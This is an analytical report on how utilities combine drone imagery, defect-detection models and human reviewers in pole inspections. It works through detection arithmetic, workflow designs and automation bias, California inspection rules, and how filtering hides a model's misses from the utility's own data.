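# Human review and automation bias in AI-assisted utility inspection

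## How a drone photograph becomes a repair order

Electric utilities inspect their poles, towers and lines to find damaged parts before they fail, black out customers or start a fire. Traditionally, an inspector looks up from the ground. Since 2019, California's large utilities have also used drones to photograph the tops of poles, where a rotted-out core or a loose bolt may be invisible from below. San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) had more than 1.9 million images from its first drone programme by the end of 2022, according to *Errata Supplemental Testimony of Jennifer Kaminsky* (2026), written by the manager who ran the programme. Because there are so many images, some utilities use machine-learning models, programs that learn from labelled examples, to pick out those that may show a defect. Each report of a possible defect is called a flag. In human review, someone decides whether a flag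 is right, whether to look at the images without one, and how soon a crew must go out.

A hypothetical utility photographs 10,000 structures, each a pole or tower with its equipment. Of these, 300 have a serious defect. The utility's model flags 90% of the defective structures and 10% of the sound ones. An inspector working without the model finds 80% of the defects. A reviewer who checks the model's flags confirms 90% of the correct ones.

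### From flight plan to work order

Kaminsky wrote the fullest public account of how a drone photograph becomes a repair order, to justify the programme's cost to the state regulator. That purpose is a reason to discount the account's praise for drones, but there is little reason to doubt its description of who does what.

SDG&E starts with a list of poles to inspect. Until 2022 it aimed to inspect nearly every pole in its fire-prone areas by drone. Since 2023 it has ranked those poles by age, material, wind exposure, the likely consequences of a fire and the damage its models predicted from earlier photographs, and it plans to inspect about 13,500 a year, roughly 15% of the total. A pilot flies a drone around each pole on the list, takes about 20 pictures and uploads them.

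The model then works in two steps, according to *Automated Visual Line Inspections*, a technology summary from EPRI, the power industry's research institute. The model first recognises a component, such as an insulator, and draws a rectangle around it. It then searches inside the rectangle for defects found in that kind of component. The output typically includes the box, a defect type such as "cracked insulator", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The utility chooses a threshold, and any possible defect that scores above it becomes a flag. With the threshold at 0.5, a crack that scores 0.72 becomes a flag and one that scores 0.42 does not.

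The next step is desktop review, in which a reviewer examines the pole's pictures on a screen instead of visiting the site, and confirms or rejects the flagged defect. (SDG&E uses its own image-processing platform later, to check inspections that people have already finished.) A confirmed defect needs a written record. At Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), this is a "tag" that names the part, the damage and the remedy, such as "crossarm, broken, replace", and carries a priority letter, according to the *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) by Filsinger Energy Partners, the utility's outside safety monitor. The record leads to a work order. If the repair calls for it, engineers calculate whether the pole can carry its load. Planners obtain permits, a crew does the work, and someone checks the repair and closes the file.

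SDG&E's reviewers are qualified electrical workers. Both they and the drone pilots come from contractors. In 2019 and 2020 the reviewers examined the photographs at desks. From 2021 SDG&E sent them into the field with the pilots so that one person could see both the pole and the photographs, report emergencies sooner and make small repairs on the spot. PG&E is at an earlier stage with models for detecting defects. It has tested about 230 models from 14 vendors on its own images, and Filsinger Energy Partners reports PG&E's position that such models would assist inspectors, not replace them.

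### Severity and the repair deadline

The reviewer also rates the defect's severity, which determines the deadline. In California the scale comes from Rule 18 of General Order 95, the state's rulebook for overhead lines. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted the levels below in its *Decision Approving a Settlement Agreement That Amends Rule 18* (2018), and Kaminsky (2026) gives the same fire deadlines.

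| Level | Risk to safety or reliability | Latest date for repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate, with high potential impact | At once, in full or by a temporary fix that lowers the level |
| 2 | Any other risk of at least moderate potential impact | 6 months for a fire risk in Tier 3, the most fire-prone zone; 12 months for a fire risk in Tier 2 or a danger to workers; 36 months otherwise |
| 3 | Low potential impact | 60 months, with exceptions for listed minor conditions |

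Assigning a priority level takes considerable judgement. The CPUC's examples put a broken insulator under both Level 1 and Level 2, and one with minor damage under Level 3, because the right level depends on where the pole stands, who can get near it and what a failure would do. A close-up of the insulator may show little of that. The rule leaves each company to describe the qualifications it requires of inspectors and of those who schedule repairs. Companies may miss a deadline for good cause, such as a landowner's refusal or a missing permit.

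PG&E uses a finer five-letter scale that runs from A, the most urgent, through X, B and E to F. Its E tags in fire areas carry the 6- and 12-month limits, and PG&E's *Job Aid Overhead Assessment* (2022) lets field staff change a tag's priority when they see the condition in person. Few findings are emergencies. SDG&E's 101,602 drone inspections between 2019 and 2023 produced 365 Level 1 findings, about one for every 278 inspections.

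### Where a defect can drop out

The process can lose track of a defect at any of six points before anyone issues a repair order with the right deadline.

1. No photograph shows it. SDG&E left about 5,000 poles out of its first programme because it had just replaced them or soon would, and flights could stall over permits, access or hostile customers. The camera may also point at the wrong part. In 2025 PG&E photographed the wires between towers along 1,550 transmission spans and wrote 85 tags for conditions that its ordinary inspections had not identified. Seven were in the most urgent class, six of those in mid-span, as Filsinger Energy Partners report. Other defects, such as decay inside a wooden pole, may never show on the surface.

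2. The image is unusable. EPRI lists the usual causes: a badly placed drone, poor light, a part cut off by the frame or hidden behind something else. Extra pictures are insurance against this, and SDG&E cut them from about 40 a pole to about 20 to save money. The share of poles with findings did not fall afterwards, but by then an inspector was also standing at the pole, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the cut.

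3. The model has never learned that type of defect. By early 2023 SDG&E's platform covered twenty types of damage. The list of what counts as a defect also moves. PG&E's 2025 instructions did not require a tag for a shipping lock left on a working transformer; the 2026 edition makes it an X tag, because the lock disables a safety device. A model trained on the older labels would have learned to treat the lock as normal.

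4. The score falls below the threshold. The crack that scored 0.42 leaves an unflagged image, which looks to the reviewer just like the image of a clean insulator. The same happens if the model fails to recognise the insulator in the first place, since it then has no rectangle to search. Where no person finds the defect either, the result is a silent miss.

5. The reviewer rejects a correct flag. This is a wrong dismissal, and it differs from a silent miss in one useful way: the flag leaves a record that someone can go back to.

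6. The severity rating is too low. Filsinger Energy Partners visited 400 structures with open tags, deliberately favouring old ones, and referred 19 to PG&E for a second look. PG&E raised the priority of five, four of them to X. All five tags dated from 2019 to 2021, so the original rating may have been wrong or the part may have got worse since. Either way the deadline no longer fitted the condition of the pole.

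A defect can still go unrepaired after it has been tagged. PG&E's review teams went through 268,702 tags in 2025 and cancelled 37,309 of them (14%), mostly because they found nothing that needed repair. Many of those cancellations were probably right, since part of the teams' job is to remove mistaken findings. Filsinger Energy Partners checked 33 high-priority cancellations and accepted 30. It asked for more information on the other three, in one case because it found no photograph or document showing that a crew had replaced the pole. An open tag doesn't make equipment safe by itself, either. One of the fires Filsinger reviewed began at a badly built clamp that had been tagged since 2021, and three yearly visits had each found no change in its condition.

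### Counting what the model finds

In the example, the model flags 270 of the 300 defective structures (90%) and 970 of the 9,700 sound ones (10%).

| | Defective | Sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 970 | 1,240 |
| Unflagged | 30 | 8,730 | 8,760 |
| All | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all structures that have a defect, here 300 of 10,000, or 3%. Sensitivity is the share of defective structures that the model flags, here 270 of 300, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound structures that it flags, here 970 of 9,700, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged structures that have a defect, here 270 of 1,240, or 22%. A reviewer at this utility therefore sees between three and four wrong flags for every correct one. The reviewer confirms 243 of the 270 correct flags and wrongly dismisses the other 27. The 30 defects that the model missed are among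 the 8,760 unflagged structures, about one in every 292.

Precision is low here mainly because defects are rare. The 3% figure is realistic for serious defects, since tags in PG&E's three most urgent classes amounted to about 2.3% of its 2025 aerial inspections in high-fire-threat areas. That rate covers only the defects inspectors found, so the true prevalence is higher by whatever they missed. If PG&E counted every tagged condition, down to the least urgent, the figure would be about 25%, and the same model with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would have a precision of 75%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as a defect and how common it was. PG&E's "Waldo" model, which identifies types of wire connector, reached a precision of 79% to 94% in tests on the three riskiest types. But it later flagged high-risk connectors at about 160,000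 of the 300,000 poles it examined, and high precision is easier to achieve when the target is that common.

Accuracy, the share of all structures that the model classifies correctly, is misleading when defects are rare. The example model classifies 270 defective and 8,730 sound structures correctly, which makes it 90% accurate. A model that flags nothing would find no defects but would be 97% accurate, because it would classify all 9,700 sound structures correctly.

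Kaminsky puts the accuracy of SDG&E's platform at over 85% across its twenty damage types but doesn't give its sensitivity or precision. The model may well be good, but the accuracy figure alone isn't enough to tell. On the example's 10,000 structures, a model would be 85% accurate if it raised 1,200 false alarms and missed all 300 defects, or if it raised 1,500 false alarms and caught every defect.

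The unit of counting can mislead in a similar way. The counts here are per structure, which is what crews repair, but models examine images. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of clean images and each sound pole has 20 of them. If the errors were independent, the model would flag 64% of sound poles at least once. To hold the false alarm rate to 10% of structures, as in the example, it could flag only about one clean image in 190. Real errors tend to cluster, since the same odd bracket turns up in several pictures of one pole, so the true effect is smaller.

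### Automation bias

None of these measures describes how the model's output changes what the reviewer sees. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated aid's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It causes two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a reviewer skims past a split crossarm in an unflagged image. A commission error is accepting an aid's wrong report, as when a shadow on an insulator is recorded as a crack and a crew drives out to a sound pole. In the example, omission errors can arise at the 30 defective structures without a flag and commission errors at the 970 sound structures with one. If the inspector would have missed the crossarm without the aid, the mistake is not due to automation bias. Experiments separate the two by comparing people who use an aid with people who work unaided. A reviewer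 who wrongly dismisses a flag makes the opposite mistake, giving the aid too little weight. Utilities already know that a similar bias can occur without a model. SDG&E kept its drone and ground inspections separate from 2019 to 2022 partly, Kaminsky testified, so that earlier findings on a pole would not sway the next inspector.

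## Deciding whether the model works before, beside or after the inspector

A utility using a model in its inspections has to decide when people see the model's flags and whether they also look at structures it didn't flag. Under filtering, the model processes the pictures first and people look only at the structures it flags. Under ranking, people look at every structure and the model only sets the order. Under marking, the inspector looks at every structure with the model's boxes already drawn on the pictures. Under second reading, the inspector finishes the inspection without seeing any of the model's output. The model then processes the same pictures, and someone reviews its flags on structures where the inspector recorded nothing.

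The choice can matter more than the quality of the model. With the same model and the same staff, filtering finds 243 of the example's 300 defects, while second reading could find about 289. Raising the model's sensitivity from 90% to 95% under filtering would find only about 14 more. But second reading takes almost nine times as much human work, so a utility that is short of inspectors may not be able to use it.

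### Filtering

In the example, reviewers open only the 1,240 flagged structures and confirm 243 of the 270 correct flags. An inspector who looked at all 10,000 structures without the model would find 240 defects. Filtering therefore finds about as many defects as ordinary inspection with 88% less work, which is a strong argument for it where inspectors are scarce.

But the match holds only if reviewers confirm at least 89% of the correct flags (240 of 270). The flags may help them reach that rate by marking where to look, but reviewers also see between three and four wrong flags for every correct one. If they recognised only 80% of the flagged defects, the share the example's inspector finds unaided, the total would fall to 216.

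Filtering also limits how many defects reviewers can find. They see all 970 of the model's false alarms and can reject them, but they never see the defects it misses. Better reviewers could raise the number found from 243 to at most 270. The other 30 stay undetected unless the utility lowers the threshold or has someone look at unflagged images, and either step adds back some of the work that filtering saved.

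Filtering may also miss different kinds of defects than an inspector does. An inspector who overlooks a split crossarm through tiredness may well spot the next one, and a colleague may spot the first one a year later. A model trained without examples of a particular failure will tend to miss it on every pole, and again at the next inspection, because similar pictures get similar scores. In the example, filtering misses 57 defects and the unaided inspector misses 60, but the 57 could include nearly every case of one dangerous type.

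A reviewer who opens only the flagged picture of a structure can miss a second defect. According to Kaminsky, SDG&E's drone inspectors recorded 49 fire or safety issues for every 100 poles in 2023, and those issues were on only 28 of the 100, an average of 1.75 per affected pole. Opening all 20 pictures of each flagged structure gives the reviewer a chance to find the second defect and still leaves 8,760 structures unopened.

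### Ranking and marking

Ranking shortens the wait for a finding without reducing the work. Suppose the example's team reviews 500 structures a day. Without ranking, the job takes 20 working days and the average defect is found around day 10. If the 1,240 flagged structures go first, the team confirms 243 defects in the first two and a half days. A week of avoidable waiting is dangerous for a Level 1 defect, which needs repair at once, but hardly matters for a Level 2 defect with a deadline of six or twelve months, unless the backlog of pictures is months long.

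A confidence score reflects how sure the model is that a defect is present and is a poor guide to how serious the defect is, so sorting by score does not sort by urgency. A small chip that scores 0.95 would go ahead of a half-detached insulator that scores 0.6. To rank by urgency, a utility has to combine the score with the type of defect and the location of the pole, which is much the same judgement that separates Level 1 from Level 2 under Rule 18.

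Because inspectors eventually look at every structure, they can find defects that the model missed. If they still find 80% of the defects on unflagged structures, that adds 24 of the 30 and brings the total to 267. The risk is that the utility stops early, for example because money runs out after the first 1,240 structures, and so ends up using the model as a filter without having decided to.

Something similar can happen with whole poles, since SDG&E's models also help choose which ones get a drone inspection each year. A crossarm with slight wear raises its pole's estimated risk, even if the wear needed no repair. Poles below the risk cutoff get only a yearly ground patrol. In 2025 SDG&E asked to reduce drone inspections from 13,500 to 6,500 a year, but the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety refused. According to Kaminsky's account of the decision, drone inspections found problems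 at a considerably higher rate than detailed ground inspections, so the reduction would probably have left hazards undiscovered.

In theory, marking gives the same 267 defects, since the inspector confirms the 243 marked ones and finds 24 of the 30 unmarked ones. It may also save some time on each picture, and models can take over part of the clerical work. Kaminsky (2026) explained in *Supplemental Rebuttal Testimony of Jennifer Kaminsky* that SDG&E developed some of its models to identify poles, crossarms and equipment so that inspectors spend less time verifying those records.

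Marking is worth its cost only if omission errors stay rare. A box can draw the inspector's eye to something overlooked, and the inspector can reject a wrong box on the spot. But the absence of a box can also make the inspector less careful. If the share of defects found on unmarked structures falls from 80% to 40% as a result, the total found drops to 255. If the inspector stops looking beyond the boxes altogether, the total drops to 243, the same as with filtering, but at the cost of a full inspection.

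If inspectors see the model's boxes from the start, the utility also cannot tell what they would have found alone, so it cannot measure what the model adds or notice that its inspectors are getting worse. Second reading, in which the inspector examines the pictures before seeing the boxes, preserves the inspector's own findings.

### Second reading

The inspector in the example finds 240 of the 300 defects and misses 60. If the model flags 90% of those 60, it flags 54, and a reviewer who confirms 90% of the flagged defects adds about 49. That brings the total to 289, or 96% of all defects. The inspector and the model both missed about six of the remaining 11, and the reviewer wrongly dismissed about five.

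This saves no labour on the first inspection and adds a second task. Assume for simplicity that the inspector reports no defects on sound structures. The model then raises 1,024 flags on structures where the inspector recorded nothing, of which 54 are correct and 970 are false alarms. People carry out 11,024 reviews in all, compared with 1,240 under filtering. Each of the 46 extra defects takes about 213 extra reviews to find.

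For a utility that already inspects every structure, second reading adds 1,024 reviews and finds 49 defects, or one for every 21 reviews. The utility's ordinary inspection finds one for every 42. So second reading is easier to justify as an addition to an existing programme than as the design for a new one.

Reviewing those flags is harder than reviewing flags under filtering, however. The inspector has already found most of the real defects, so the reviewer sees about 18 wrong flags for every correct one. Someone who rejects flags all day may start to reject them too quickly. If the reviewer confirmed only 60% of the correct flags, second reading would add 32 defects instead of 49. The choice of reviewer probably also matters, since an inspector who has just passed a pole as sound has some reason to defend that decision. At SDG&E, supervisory staff review the models' output.

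Much of second reading's advantage over marking comes from the extra human judgement. Under marking, a person gets one chance to judge each flagged defect, and wrongly dismisses 27 of the 270. In second reading, the inspector has already found most of those defects before anyone sees a flag, so wrong dismissals lose only about five. This difference accounts for the whole gap between 267 and 289.

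### When the inspector and the model miss the same defects

The figure of 289 assumes that the model's misses are independent of the inspector's, so that it flags 90% of the defects the inspector overlooked, just as it flags 90% of all defects. That is probably optimistic, because both depend on the same pictures. If a bracket half hides a crack, or glare washes out an insulator, both the inspector and the model are more likely to miss the defect. The 60 defects left after the first inspection are therefore likely to be harder to detect than average.

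In the worst case, all 30 of the model's misses are among the 60 the inspector missed. The model then flags the other 30, the reviewer confirms 27, and the total is 267 instead of 289. The model's overall sensitivity is 90% in both cases, so a utility cannot predict the total from that figure alone. The misses could also overlap less than chance would suggest, for example if inspectors mostly miss things through fatigue. With no overlap, second reading would find 294.

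Ranking and marking have the same problem. If the inspector cannot see any of the 30 defects the model missed, reviewing the unflagged structures adds no detections.

| Arrangement | Structures in the first review | Later reviews of flags | Defects found if misses are independent | Defects found if misses overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 10,000 | 0 | 240 | 240 |
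| Filtering | 1,240 | 0 | 243 | 243 |
| Ranking or marking | 10,000 | 0 | 267 | 243 |
| Second reading | 10,000 | about 1,000 | 289 | 267 |

The rows for ranking and marking assume that the inspector takes as much care over unflagged structures as an unaided inspector would.

Training can make a model more likely to miss the same defects as the inspectors. SDG&E used its inspectors' findings to train and validate its early models. If inspectors regularly overlook some kind of damage, their labels mark it as sound, and a model trained on those labels will tend to pass it too. Validation against the same labels then hides the problem. It also counts a false alarm whenever the model flags a real defect that the inspector missed, although finding such defects is the purpose of a second reader. Having someone re-examine the disagreements before scoring the model avoids this miscounting. Kaminsky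 does not explain how SDG&E calculated its accuracy figure of over 85%, so it is unclear whether the company did this.

Sending the inspector to the pole, as SDG&E now does, should reduce the overlap, because the inspector can look from other angles and notice things no photograph shows. A reviewer at a desk has only the photographs given to the model. Estimating how much overlap remains is a separate statistical problem.

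### What utilities have chosen

SDG&E uses second reading. By the end of 2022 it had used models to check over 65,000 finished drone inspections, about three quarters of its total. It had asked for bids in late 2018, found no vendor with a ready-made product, and had contractors develop models from its own drone photographs. It had more than 30 models by the end of 2020 and more than 75 by the end of 2022, and it now runs over 90. The models run on a platform called Intelligent Image Processing, which also handles pictures from fleet vehicles and mobile devices.

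Kaminsky's testimony is somewhat ambiguous about what the models check. Her direct testimony says they look for damage the inspector missed, while her rebuttal describes them as an additional check on conditions that people had already identified. Running a model on poles the inspector passed can catch omissions, while running it on the inspector's findings can catch mistaken ones before a crew drives out. SDG&E may well do both, but only checking the passed poles can produce anything like the example's 49 extra defects. Kaminsky doesn't say how many defects the models added to the inspectors' findings, and that count would be a far better measure of the value of second reading than the accuracy figure is.

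SDG&E spent $21.7 million on developing the models from 2019 to 2023, or about $214 for each drone inspection in those years, on top of an average inspection cost of $662. The model cost per inspection should fall as the company reuses the models, and Kaminsky says that capital spending on them in 2025 was under 1% of the total to date. The cost of an inspection itself fell from $1,281 a pole in 2019 to $486 in 2023. Kaminsky attributes the savings to smaller field crews, fewer photographs, better flight-planning software and cheaper contracts, among other things. She does not list the damage-detection models, as one would expect if they run after the inspector has finished.

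A February 2026 DISTRIBUTECH conference abstract, *Evolution of Compliance Risk Assessment*, credits the same platform with a large cut in manual review time. A second reading cannot shorten the first inspection, so any such saving must come from other uses of the platform. It could plausibly come from work such as SDG&E's search for porcelain surge arresters, which can throw sparks or molten material when they fail. SDG&E used the platform to locate about 2,500 of them without sending people out to look.

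Southern California Edison is running pilots that seem to combine marking with second reading. In its annual report to the wildfire-safety office, the company says it evaluated models to supplement defect identification and to support quality review of inspectors' findings (Southern California Edison, 2026). It deployed 11 models in 2025 and started work on eight more for 2026. Together, the models deployed since 2023 can detect more than 30 defect conditions and more than 90 classes of object. Edison's plan measures progress by the number of models deployed, which reflects effort but not how many defects were found.

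Alyssa Grigoryan, who manages Edison's aerial inspections, has described something closer to ranking. LandingAI, a computer-vision company, quotes her as saying that models pick out deteriorated structures "so they can be inspected first". She added that Edison would still need inspectors. The order of inspection could matter a good deal at Edison's scale. Around 2021 its drone programme carried out more than 200,000 inspections a year in fire-prone areas, according to *Drones and AI*, an article by Netter, one of Edison's own writers. The annual report does not mention ranking among the purposes of the pilots, so it is uncertain how far Edison has adopted it.

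PG&E has not yet decided whether its models will work before, beside or after the inspector. Its research project EPIC 4.22, which ran the trial of about 230 models from 14 vendors, is testing whether models can flag cracks, contamination and other conditions on a sample of components. Filsinger Energy Partners report that the models could pre-process pictures to make human inspection faster and more accurate, or rank them to set which ones inspectors see first. "Pre-process" could mean drawing boxes on every picture or removing the pictures without flags. PG&E also hopes that skilled staff will spend more of their time on the pictures that need human judgement, which suggests at least some filtering. It asked vendors for proof-of-concept proposals in December 2025 and planned to measure the models' performance within its normal inspection work during 2026.

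ComEd launched a pilot in Illinois in 2025 that uses drones and AI to search for damaged poles (CBS News, *ComEd's pilot program uses drones, AI to search for damaged power poles*, 2026). That description would fit any of the four arrangements.

The clearest case of filtering at these companies is PG&E's Waldo, a model that identifies connectors rather than defects. PG&E's records do not show which connectors are where, and three of its 14 or more connector types caused 65% of the fires started by connectors between 2021 and 2024. PG&E considered having people search its old aerial pictures but decided that this would be too slow and expensive. It estimates that Waldo saves 7,600 hours a year compared with a manual inventory, although it had already decided not to do one.

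For the same reason, filtering is much safer here than in an inspection. If Waldo misses a risky connector, PG&E still knows as much about that pole as it did before, because nobody was going to look for the connector. But if a utility filters pictures that inspectors now examine one by one, each miss may be a defect that a person would have found.

That difference also bears on a dispute about where SDG&E is heading. Bill Powers, an engineer who testified for the Protect Our Communities Foundation, argued that the company appeared to be aiming to replace field inspectors with automation in the long term. Kaminsky denied it, and the record up to 2023 supports her, since qualified workers did all the drone inspections. But she also looked forward to models assessing pictures collected outside inspections and limiting the number that a worker has to review. This filtering takes nothing away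 from the existing inspections as long as SDG&E applies it only to pictures that no inspector would otherwise have seen. Powers's concern would become much more serious if the company extended it to the inspection pictures.

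## Deciding what happens to images the model does not flag

In the example, the model leaves 8,760 of the 10,000 structures unflagged, and 30 of those have a serious defect. A utility that filters can have people review all the unflagged structures later, give them a quicker look, review a random sample, or store the images until the next inspection cycle. The table assumes that the team handles 500 structures a day, starts with the flagged ones, and finds 80% of the defects in a full review. It also assumes that a quick look is four times as fast and finds 40% of the defects, but no utility seems to have published a detection rate for quick looks.

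| Treatment of the 8,760 | Extra working days | Defects found, of 30 | When the review ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review later | 17.5 | 24 | After about four weeks |
| Lighter review | 4.4 | 12 | After about a week and a half |
| Random sample of a tenth | 1.8 | 2 or 3 | Within a week |
| Storage | 0 | 0 | No review |

Reviewing all the unflagged images later gives the same result as ranking them, provided the review happens. A lighter review might mean opening two or three overview pictures per structure instead of all 20. A team with few hours would do well to start with images that scored just under the threshold and with poles where a failure could start a fire. A random sample can measure the model's misses but finds few of them, since about 27 of the 30 defects fall outside it.

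### How long a missed defect can wait

Whatever these reviews miss has to wait for the next inspection. The California Public Utilities Commission's *General Order Number 165* (2017) sets the longest gap allowed between inspections of distribution lines, the local network that serves streets and homes. Utilities must patrol overhead equipment every year in urban areas and in the two most fire-prone zones, and every two years in other rural areas. They must inspect it in detail every five years. The order defines a year in a way that allows up to three months' grace. If a utility patrols a city pole on 1 March 2026, the next patrol can be as late as 30 June 2027. If it also inspects the pole in detail that day, the next detailed inspection can wait until June 2031, assuming the grace period counts once. The order sets no maximum for transmission lines. SDG&E patrols those every year and inspects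 them in detail every three years.

A patrol or ground inspection may not find a defect the model missed, since some damage is not visible from below. Kaminsky reports that in 2022 SDG&E's drone inspections found fire or safety issues on 25% of poles, while its detailed inspections found them on 2.5%. The comparison is rough because the two programmes covered different poles. A defect that only a drone can see will probably go unnoticed until the next flight.

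No rule sets a deadline for that flight. At 13,500 inspections a year, SDG&E would need almost seven years to cover its roughly 90,000 poles in risky areas, even if it visited each pole only once. Kaminsky's testimony includes four pairs of photographs, each pair from successive drone visits to the same pole. The visits were 16 to 44 months apart, and these were poles that the company's risk ranking had moved up the list. When the model misses damage, the pole ranks lower than it should, which can delay its next visit further.

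These gaps are long compared with the 6- and 12-month deadlines for fire risks, and no deadline starts for a defect until someone records it.

### Whether machine screening counts as an inspection

General Order 165 doesn't mention software, and it is unclear whether any regulator has ruled on machine screening without human review. But such screening is hard to call a detailed inspection, which the order defines as careful examination of individual pieces of equipment, with routine diagnostic tests where appropriate, and a rating and record of the condition of each. A model that only reports possible defects doesn't rate the equipment it passes. The utility must also record "the inspector" for every inspection. The order doesn't define the term, but it would be odd to name an inspector when no person had looked at the images.

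From 2019 to 2022, qualified electrical workers examined SDG&E's drone pictures, but the company did not count this work as detailed inspection. The workers were looking only for fire and safety hazards, so they did not record every rule violation, such as a missing high-voltage sign. A model that covers twenty types of damage has a narrower scope than those workers did.

The answer is less clear for patrols. The order defines a patrol as a simple visual inspection designed to identify obvious problems, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *General Order 165 Annual Reports by Utilities* describes it as a walk, drive or fly-by. Kaminsky says a drone inspection can satisfy the patrol requirement if it is done within the required interval. A utility could argue that a model can spot a leaning pole as well as a person driving past. It would need to be confident in that argument, because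 it reports its overdue inspections to the regulator each year under penalty of perjury.

For transmission lines, the order requires each utility to write and follow its own procedures, which gives utilities more freedom to use machine screening. Until a regulator rules on such screening, the cautious course is to filter only images taken in addition to the required inspections, and to keep a named person responsible for each required inspection.

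### Why an unflagged structure may not be sound

The model flags a structure only when a defect score passes the threshold. An unflagged structure may still have a defect that scored too low, is of a type the model does not cover, or appears only in images the model cannot interpret.

An unflagged image may show a hazard that is not on the model's list of defect types. In September 2023 a bird touched a PG&E transmission line, which energised a steel pole and a metal fence resting against it, and two acres burned. Filsinger Energy Partners report that PG&E already had three tags on that line for fences too close to its equipment, but its inspectors had missed that a fence was touching the pole. PG&E's documents had not listed this kind of contact as a fire risk. The company later identified 43 open tags for metal touching steel structures and revised its inspection instructions. A model trained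 on the earlier labels would not have learned to flag such contact. Human reviewers can miss such hazards too, as the inspectors did here, but they can report something odd that is not on a checklist.

The model may not flag a picture because it is too blurred for the model to recognise the part. Utilities should store "not assessed" as a separate result, so that such a picture is not mistaken for a clean one. One way to find these cases is to compare the parts the model recognised with the parts listed for that pole. If the records list three insulators and the model found two, someone should check the pictures. This method works only if the records are accurate.

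A clear picture may also show the wrong side of a part. In its 2025 pilot on the wires between towers, PG&E took close-up pictures from both sides at intervals of about 50 feet. Inspectors identified 2,044 splices, the joints in a wire, on spans where the regular drone inspections had identified 774. If the model had flagged nothing in the regular pictures, inspectors could have concluded little about the condition of the other 1,270. The same applies to the 20 pictures of a pole. One flagged view should be enough to flag the structure, however many other views look clean, and a reviewer should not reject a flag just because the part looks fine from another angle.

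### Models that leave out what nobody asked about

General-purpose AI models, which can describe a picture in response to written instructions, may not solve the problem of unlisted hazards. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether they mention a danger when the instruction is about something else. Its evidence comes from radiology and driving, not power lines.

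Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When told to report all significant findings, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned the second finding almost every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the second finding. Narrowing the instructions had a weaker effect in 36 driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous.

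In a second experiment, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. Neither OpenAI model mentioned the star while counting, and the two Anthropic models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything they saw, the models reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases.

A model asked about a nodule may omit other findings because it is only following instructions. For a utility, the defect goes unreported whatever the reason, but a separate check of the unflagged images could ask for anything unusual. In a trial with 24 scenarios, a similar check with an open-ended instruction recovered every omitted finding. The trial was small, though, and on 8,760 structures such a question could produce a great many false alarms.

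Newer models have surpassed the four in these experiments, and one flagship model in Shin's wider set of seven kept reporting hazards despite narrow instructions, so the exact percentages will not apply to a model a utility buys today. Asking a broader question does not help with the conventional detectors EPRI describes, because they take no written instructions.

### How missed defects disappear from the data

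Filtering also affects what the utility can learn about its own model. If people label only flagged images, the following happens in the example:

1. The model flags 1,240 structures, of which 270 have a defect.
2. Reviewers open those structures, confirm 243 defects and reject the other 997 flags. The rejections include 27 wrong dismissals.
3. The utility saves these decisions as labels. Nobody labels the 8,760 unflagged structures, so the database either leaves them out or treats them as sound.
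4. To measure sensitivity, the utility takes all the defects it knows about and counts how many the model flagged. The answer is 243 of 243, or 100%. The true figure is 90%, and 30 defects remain unseen.
5. The utility trains the next model on the same labels. If it leaves out the unflagged structures, the new model sees only defects that the old one could already recognise. If it treats them as sound, the new model learns from 30 examples that such damage is normal.
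6. At the next inspection the new model tends to pass the same kinds of defects, and the measured sensitivity is again 100%.

The measurement would give 100% for almost any model. A model that flagged only half of the 300 defects would produce 135 confirmed findings, and it would still score 100% because it had flagged all 135.

It can also lead the utility to reject an improvement. Suppose a new model flags 20 of the 30 defects that the old one missed but fails to flag five of the 243 confirmed ones. Its true sensitivity is 95%, up from the old model's 90%. Against the old labels, however, its sensitivity is 98%, down from the old model's 100%. If the database treats unflagged structures as sound, the 20 newly found defects also count as false alarms.

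Second reading largely avoids this, because the inspector's findings do not depend on the flags. If the model's misses are independent of the inspector's, the model flags 216 of the inspector's 240 defects, which gives the correct sensitivity of 90%. But if the inspector overlooked every defect the model missed, the model flags all 240 and the measured sensitivity is 100% again.

A utility that filters needs some labels that do not depend on the model's flags. The most useful labels come from people reviewing a random sample of unflagged structures, ideally mixed with flagged ones and with the model's output hidden. When a patrol, repair crew or outage investigation finds a defect, the utility can also check whether it was visible in the last photographs of that structure. This provides real examples of defects the model missed, which can be used for training. It cannot give a reliable sensitivity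 figure, because it favours defects that are visible from the ground or have already caused a failure. The utility must also have kept the photographs. General Order 165 requires utilities to keep records of patrols and detailed inspections for at least ten years, but does not list photographs among the items to be kept.

### A missed gas pipe in the sewer videos

PG&E's gas business offers a real example of filtering, though in sewers rather than on power lines. Crews who install gas pipes by drilling sideways underground sometimes drill through a sewer without knowing it and leave the gas pipe running through it, which is called a cross bore. According to PG&E, a plumber who later cleans the sewer can damage the gas pipe and cause a leak. The company therefore sends cameras through sewers to look for cross bores, and people have to watch the videos.

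SewerAI, a company that sells software for this work, tested its model on 1,040 videos, 40 of which showed known cross bores. According to SewerAI's *Cross-bore analysis with 70% reduction in review time & 100% accuracy*, the model cut 64 hours of footage to 19 hours of flagged clips. Technicians needed 32 hours to review the clips, compared with 108 hours for a review without the model. The model found 39 of the 40 cross bores. SewerAI's *AI-Powered Cross Bore Safety Program Reduces Review Time by 70%* attributes the miss to heavy deposits that hid the pipe.

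Both accounts also claim that human review brought the final result to 100%, which is hard to reconcile with the method. The technicians reviewed only the flagged clips, so if the missed cross bore was in the other 45 hours of footage, nobody would have seen it. SewerAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the model had flagged another part of the same video for a different reason, and a technician noticed the pipe there. Or the company may have retrained the model and run it on the same videos again, in which case the second result was not a fair test.

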